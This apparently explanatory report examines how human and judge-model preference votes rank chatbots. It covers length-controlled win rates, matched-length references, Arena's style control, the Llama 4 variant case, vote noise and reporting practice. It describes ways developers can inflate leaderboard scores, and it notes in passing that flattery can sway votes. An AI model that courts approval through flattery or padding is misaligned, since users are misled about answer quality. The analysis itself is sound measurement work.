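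Chen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, so their results do not separate the effect of desirability from that of correctness. The large weight they found for length may also partly reflect the dataset. Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one could easily add something useful, whereas Arena responses averaged about 800 tokens.

A low weight for accuracy in these analyses could mean that voters missed errors or that they noticed them but forgave them. The same is true of the small weight for factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' regression. Better fact-checking tools would change many votes only if voters had missed the errors.

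A feature can also matter a great deal to voters but decide few votes if the answers they compare often don't differ on it. In nearly 40% of the Arena comparisons where voters did not reject both answers, GLM 5.2 gave the two answers the same accuracy score. By that measure, a voter who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either answer. If chatbots become more accurate, such pairs may become more common, and style could decide more votes even if people care about truth as much as before.

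## What a win rate measures and how it can be corrected

If longer and better-formatted answers win votes, a win rate partly measures length and formatting. AlpacaEval adjusts for length afterwards, by regression. AdapAlpaca, a variant of the benchmark, instead compares answers of similar length, and Arena adds terms for style to the statistical model that produces its ratings. Each method estimates the result under conditions different from those in which the annotators chose, so a corrected figure can be far from the raw one without being wrong.

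### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's developers at first left length alone, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. Once the benchmark had become a public leaderboard, though, model developers could climb it by making their models more verbose. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference responses. They model the judge's choice as

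$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is how much stronger the tested model is than the baseline in general. The middle term is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences in length and $\phi_m$ is how much length helps this model. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length adds less. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The calculation has three steps:

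1. Fit the formula to all the models on the leaderboard together, to estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties and fit the other weights for each model separately, so that a new entry does not change older scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the probability of winning for each of the 805 instructions, and take the average.

Suppose a model's general strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, $\phi_m$ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference responses. If we ignore the difficulty term, length adds tanh(1), or 0.76, so the model wins σ(0.36), or 59%, of its comparisons. Without the length term, it would win σ(−0.4), or 40%.

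To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. An ideal correction would give each model nearly the same score under both instructions.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, standard, verbose | Length-controlled: concise, standard, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
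| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4, 15.8, 23.2 | 21.6, 30.2, 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4, 9.2, 12.8 | 15.8, 19.3, 22.0 |

The correction works very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and verbose answers shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Both gaps shrank relative to the corrected scores, which were higher. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

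Length control also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Arena's rankings of 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, so the increase suggests that AlpacaEval's judge model favoured long responses more than Arena's voters did, not that the voters ignored length. With so few models, the increase could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A developer could exploit this method. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only good ones about as long as the reference responses. The short answers lost and the full ones did well, so the regression attributed the losses to length and removed them. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues now add a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small unless the data clearly support a larger value, which reduced the inflated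 figure to 12.2%. They also tried a simpler correction that averages the win rate on answers longer than the reference with the win rate on shorter ones, but the same manipulation raised that score by 40.8 points.

### Reference responses of matching length

Hu and colleagues match responses by length instead of using the regression. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 Turbo reference responses to every AlpacaEval instruction, one in each of the ranges 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference response in the same range, and the researchers calculate the win rate as usual.

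This is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on a formula for the effect of length. But the lengths match only roughly. The reference responses in the second band average 355 words, so a tested answer of 210 words is still compared with a much longer one.

The reference responses also differ in strength. Against GPT-4's normal answers, those in the shortest band win 20.7% of comparisons and those in the 600–800-word band win 71.2%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer set would beat the shorter one about 90% of the time. Two chatbots could therefore each score 50% on AdapAlpaca, one with 150-word answers and the other with 700-word answers, even though the judge would strongly favour the second. AdapAlpaca measures how good an answer is for its length, so it is a poor guide to which chatbot people would rather use.

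### Does the human comparison refute length control?

Hu and colleagues collected human judgements of three sets of GPT-4 answers: concise ones, detailed ones, and ones written with the "Quality Enhancement" prompt. The 25 raters worked in the technology industry and knew about language models. Five of them judged each pair of answers. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Answers | People, normal reference | GPT-4 judge, normal reference | Length-controlled | People, matched length | GPT-4 judge, matched length |
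|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |

When the answers were matched in length, the judge's figures differed from the human raters' by about one point, compared with about four points when the reference was GPT-4's normal answer. The same was true of answers by Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. This is good evidence that a judge model is a more reliable substitute for these raters when both answers are similar in length.

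It is less clear that the judge's original error was a bias towards longer answers. If GPT-4 favoured length more than people did, it should have chosen the concise answers less often than people, but it chose them more often (15.96% against 10.81%).

Hu and colleagues also conclude that length control has inherent problems, but their evidence, the large gap between the length-controlled figure of 35.16% and the human figure of 10.81%, does not establish this. The human raters compared short answers with long ones, while the length-controlled figure estimates the result if the answers had been equally long. If people disliked the concise answers mainly for being short, a perfect correction would give a figure well above 10.81%.

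The human results at matched length are a fairer standard. The length-controlled figures differ from them by 5.6 points for concise answers, 1.9 for detailed ones and 9.5 for Quality Enhancement, compared with 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 points by the researchers' standard. But even by this fairer standard, length control is inaccurate for concise answers from the other two models. At matched length, people chose Llama's concise answers 7.2% of the time, compared with a length-controlled figure of 25.7%, and Qwen's 8.6% of the time, compared with 31.0%.

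Part of the difficulty is that two answers can become equally long in two ways. AdapAlpaca swaps the long reference response for a short one. Dubois and colleagues want to know what would happen if the tested answer were as long as the reference response. We can roughly check their version by looking at what the same models achieve when nobody asks them to be concise:

| Model | Length-controlled estimate from concise answers | Raw win rate of normal answers | Win rate of concise answers at matched length |
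|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7 | 34.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 31.0 | 28.3 | 7.4 |

All these figures come from the GPT-4 judge. For Llama and Qwen, the length-controlled estimate is much closer to the result for normal answers, which it is meant to predict. This check is rough because their normal answers may not be exactly as long as the reference responses. For GPT-4, the estimate is 15 points too low. Length control therefore predicts the result for normal answers imprecisely, and Hu and colleagues mostly tested it on a different question.

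The regression is least reliable when a model's answers are nearly always longer or nearly always shorter than the reference responses. Suppose they are 500 words longer on average, with a standard deviation of 200. The length feature is then tanh(2.5), or 0.99, for a typical answer, and still 0.91 for one that is 200 words shorter. Because the feature hardly varies, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the general strength of the model. This may explain why length control lowered the win rate of GPT-4's own answers of 800 to 1,000 words from 67.0% to 36.2%, when the corrected figures for the four shorter bands were all between 43.8% and 54.3%.

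AdapAlpaca also matches lengths imperfectly. GPT-4 wrote both the concise answers and the reference responses in the shortest length band, yet people chose the concise answers only 29.56% of the time. The concise answers average 112 words and those reference responses average 146, so the comparison may still favour the longer text.

### How much of a gain from training is length?

Preference training tends to make answers longer, so developers need to know how much of a gain in win rate comes from length. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge answers from TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after preference training with DPO.

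| Model size | AlpacaEval, before and after | Gain | Matched lengths, before and after | Gain | Average words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 | 204 → 283 |
| 13 billion | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 | 193 → 277 |
| 70 billion | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 | 184 → 267 |

When answer lengths were matched, 84% of the 70B model's gain from DPO in percentage points remained, so DPO did more than lengthen the answers. In utility, however, the model's gain fell from 0.85 on AlpacaEval to 0.57 with matched lengths, so only 67% remained. For the two smaller models, just over half remained.

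Hu and colleagues describe the remaining gain as an increase in human preference, but only GPT-4 judged these answers. No one checked whether the longer answers were more accurate.

### Style control on Arena

Arena corrects its ratings for style directly. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced this "style control" in August 2024. According to Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the first version covers four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It works as follows:

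1. Count each feature $k$ in both answers, giving $a_k$ and $b_k$.
2. Calculate the relative difference $Z_k=(a_k-b_k)/(a_k+b_k)$ and put all the features on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens then counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).
3. Fit the chatbots' ratings $r$ and the style weights $g_k$ to all the votes at once, using

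$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(r_A-r_B+\sum_k g_kZ_k\Big)$$

4. Rank the chatbots by $r$ alone, which amounts to assuming that every pair of answers has the same style.

Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this formula gives length the same weight for every chatbot. Length mattered far more than the other three features. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

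In April 2025, Arena tried adding the number of emoji and a judge model's rating of the answer's tone, from very negative to very positive, to its style controls. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. Arena said it would soon apply these controls to every category. Three months later, LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, released votes whose style control data still consisted of token and formatting counts.

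Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard has shown ratings without style control by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there.

Arena has also extended the regression to cover influences other than style. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left. A model also had an advantage if one from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each influence.

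### Removing style can remove quality

A correction for length should remove the advantage of padding without removing that of a good explanation, but a word count doesn't show which of the two made a response longer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it both longer and better.

Style control can lower a win rate that needs no correction. Suppose voters have no bias towards length, but value a worked explanation at 0.6 units of utility and padding at nothing. If half of the long answers on the site contain explanations and the other half contain padding, the regression may estimate the value of length at 0.3 on average. Against a terse rival that is otherwise equal, style control would then lower the win rate of a chatbot that explains its answers from 65% to 57%, and that of a chatbot that pads them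 from 50% to 43%.

Correcting a win rate for tone may also remove credit that a chatbot earned. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and suspects that this is because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. An insulting reply to such a request follows the instruction, but a regression that treats tone only as style may discount it.

Whether to correct for a feature therefore depends on what the ranking is for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Someone who wants to know which model writes better answers should make that adjustment, but someone choosing a chatbot for everyday tasks may not want it, because slow answers make a chatbot less pleasant to use. Publishing both versions, as Arena does, lets readers see how much the adjustment changes the ranking.

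Even a perfect style correction would not make a win rate a measure of correctness. Voters could still miss false claims, and features that the correction doesn't measure, such as flattery, could still influence their votes.

### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entered model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the site and changed its policies.

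When Arena controlled for formatting, tone and emoji, the experimental model and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Part of the experimental model's original rank therefore came from presentation features that a program or a judge model can measure. The drop does not show that its answers were less accurate.

The main problem, which style control could not have revealed, was that leaderboard readers might choose the public model because of votes for a different one. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants an early score must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

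Developers may still test several unreleased variants in private and release the one they prefer. This can inflate a score by luck. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Arena therefore treats such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes remove the inflation due to luck, but the developer may still have picked the variant whose manner voters liked best.

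### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

People do not always make the same choice when they judge a pair of answers again, and the corrections so far do not account for this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 cases (68%).

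Participants favoured the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing their reward model. The sample is small, and answers that use personal information may be unusually hard to compare, so 68% is not a general figure for human judgements.

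In a simple model, each person has a usual preference between two answers and picks the preferred one with probability $p$ each time. If someone makes the same comparison twice, their choices agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. When $p$ is 0.8, this equals 0.68, and even a perfect predictor of people's usual preferences would match only 80% of their recorded choices. Noise also pulls win rates towards 50%. If 70% of people usually prefer a chatbot's answer, its expected win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

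More votes make that 62% more precise but do not bring it closer to 70%. To estimate the share who usually prefer the answer, researchers need to ask some people twice.

### Careless votes

Some annotators hardly read the answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

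Careless votes do little harm to a ranking if they are random and fall evenly on all chatbots. If 20% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 58%, and the order of the chatbots stays the same. Careless votes that follow a pattern can do more harm. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but 5% of voters always pick the longer answer without reading either, and one chatbot writes the longer answer 80% of the time. That chatbot will win 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 51.5%, of their comparisons. This gives it a lead of about 10 Elo points, enough to separate two closely ranked chatbots.

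Arena's filters seem to have little effect. When the site began to apply them more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed very little, although scores based on few votes could move more. This small change does not rule out careless voting that the filters miss.

Win rates also depend on when in a conversation people vote. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 data were the first in their conversation. After each vote, two new chatbots continue the conversation from the winning answer. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. A rating based on first replies therefore may not predict which chatbot people prefer in a long conversation.

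### Preference, human-likeness and use

A high win rate doesn't necessarily mean that people find a chatbot human-like or will keep using it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a more human tone didn't significantly raise ratings. Heavy use doesn't guarantee quality either, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

What people do with an answer may be more informative than how they vote on it. Since June 2026, Arena has had a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. A download suggests that the user found the work worth keeping, though it doesn't show that the work was correct.

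Measures of behaviour can also be flawed. One of Arena's scores originally counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after a correction from the user. An agent that made many mistakes therefore had many chances to earn credit, while one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to cover every reply it can judge.

### Reporting a win rate

Readers can interpret a win rate only if they know who chose, between what, and under which instructions. A careful report should therefore state:

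- whether the annotators were people or judge models, who the people were or which version of the model it was, and what they had to decide
- where the prompts came from, and whether the annotators had written them
- which reference response or rival chatbots the tested model faced, and whether the tested version is the one the public can use
- how many comparisons there were, how the researchers counted ties and rejected pairs, and how uncertain the result is
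- how long the answers on each side were, with the raw win rate printed next to any corrected one and a list of the features in the correction
- how often annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier choices, and which votes the researchers removed
- how often the answers on each side were correct, according to someone who checked them without regard to the votes.

An invented example shows that this can be done briefly. "Our public model won 56% of 805 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's fixed answers (95% interval 53% to 59%), counting each tie as half a win. Three paid crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access and chose the answer they would rather receive. All three agreed on 48% of pairs, and workers who judged a pair twice chose the same answer 70% of the time. We removed 4% of votes because workers failed attention checks. Our answers were 40% longer on average,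 and we estimate a win rate of 51% at equal length. Fact-checkers who did not see the votes found errors in 12% of our answers and 9% of the reference answers."
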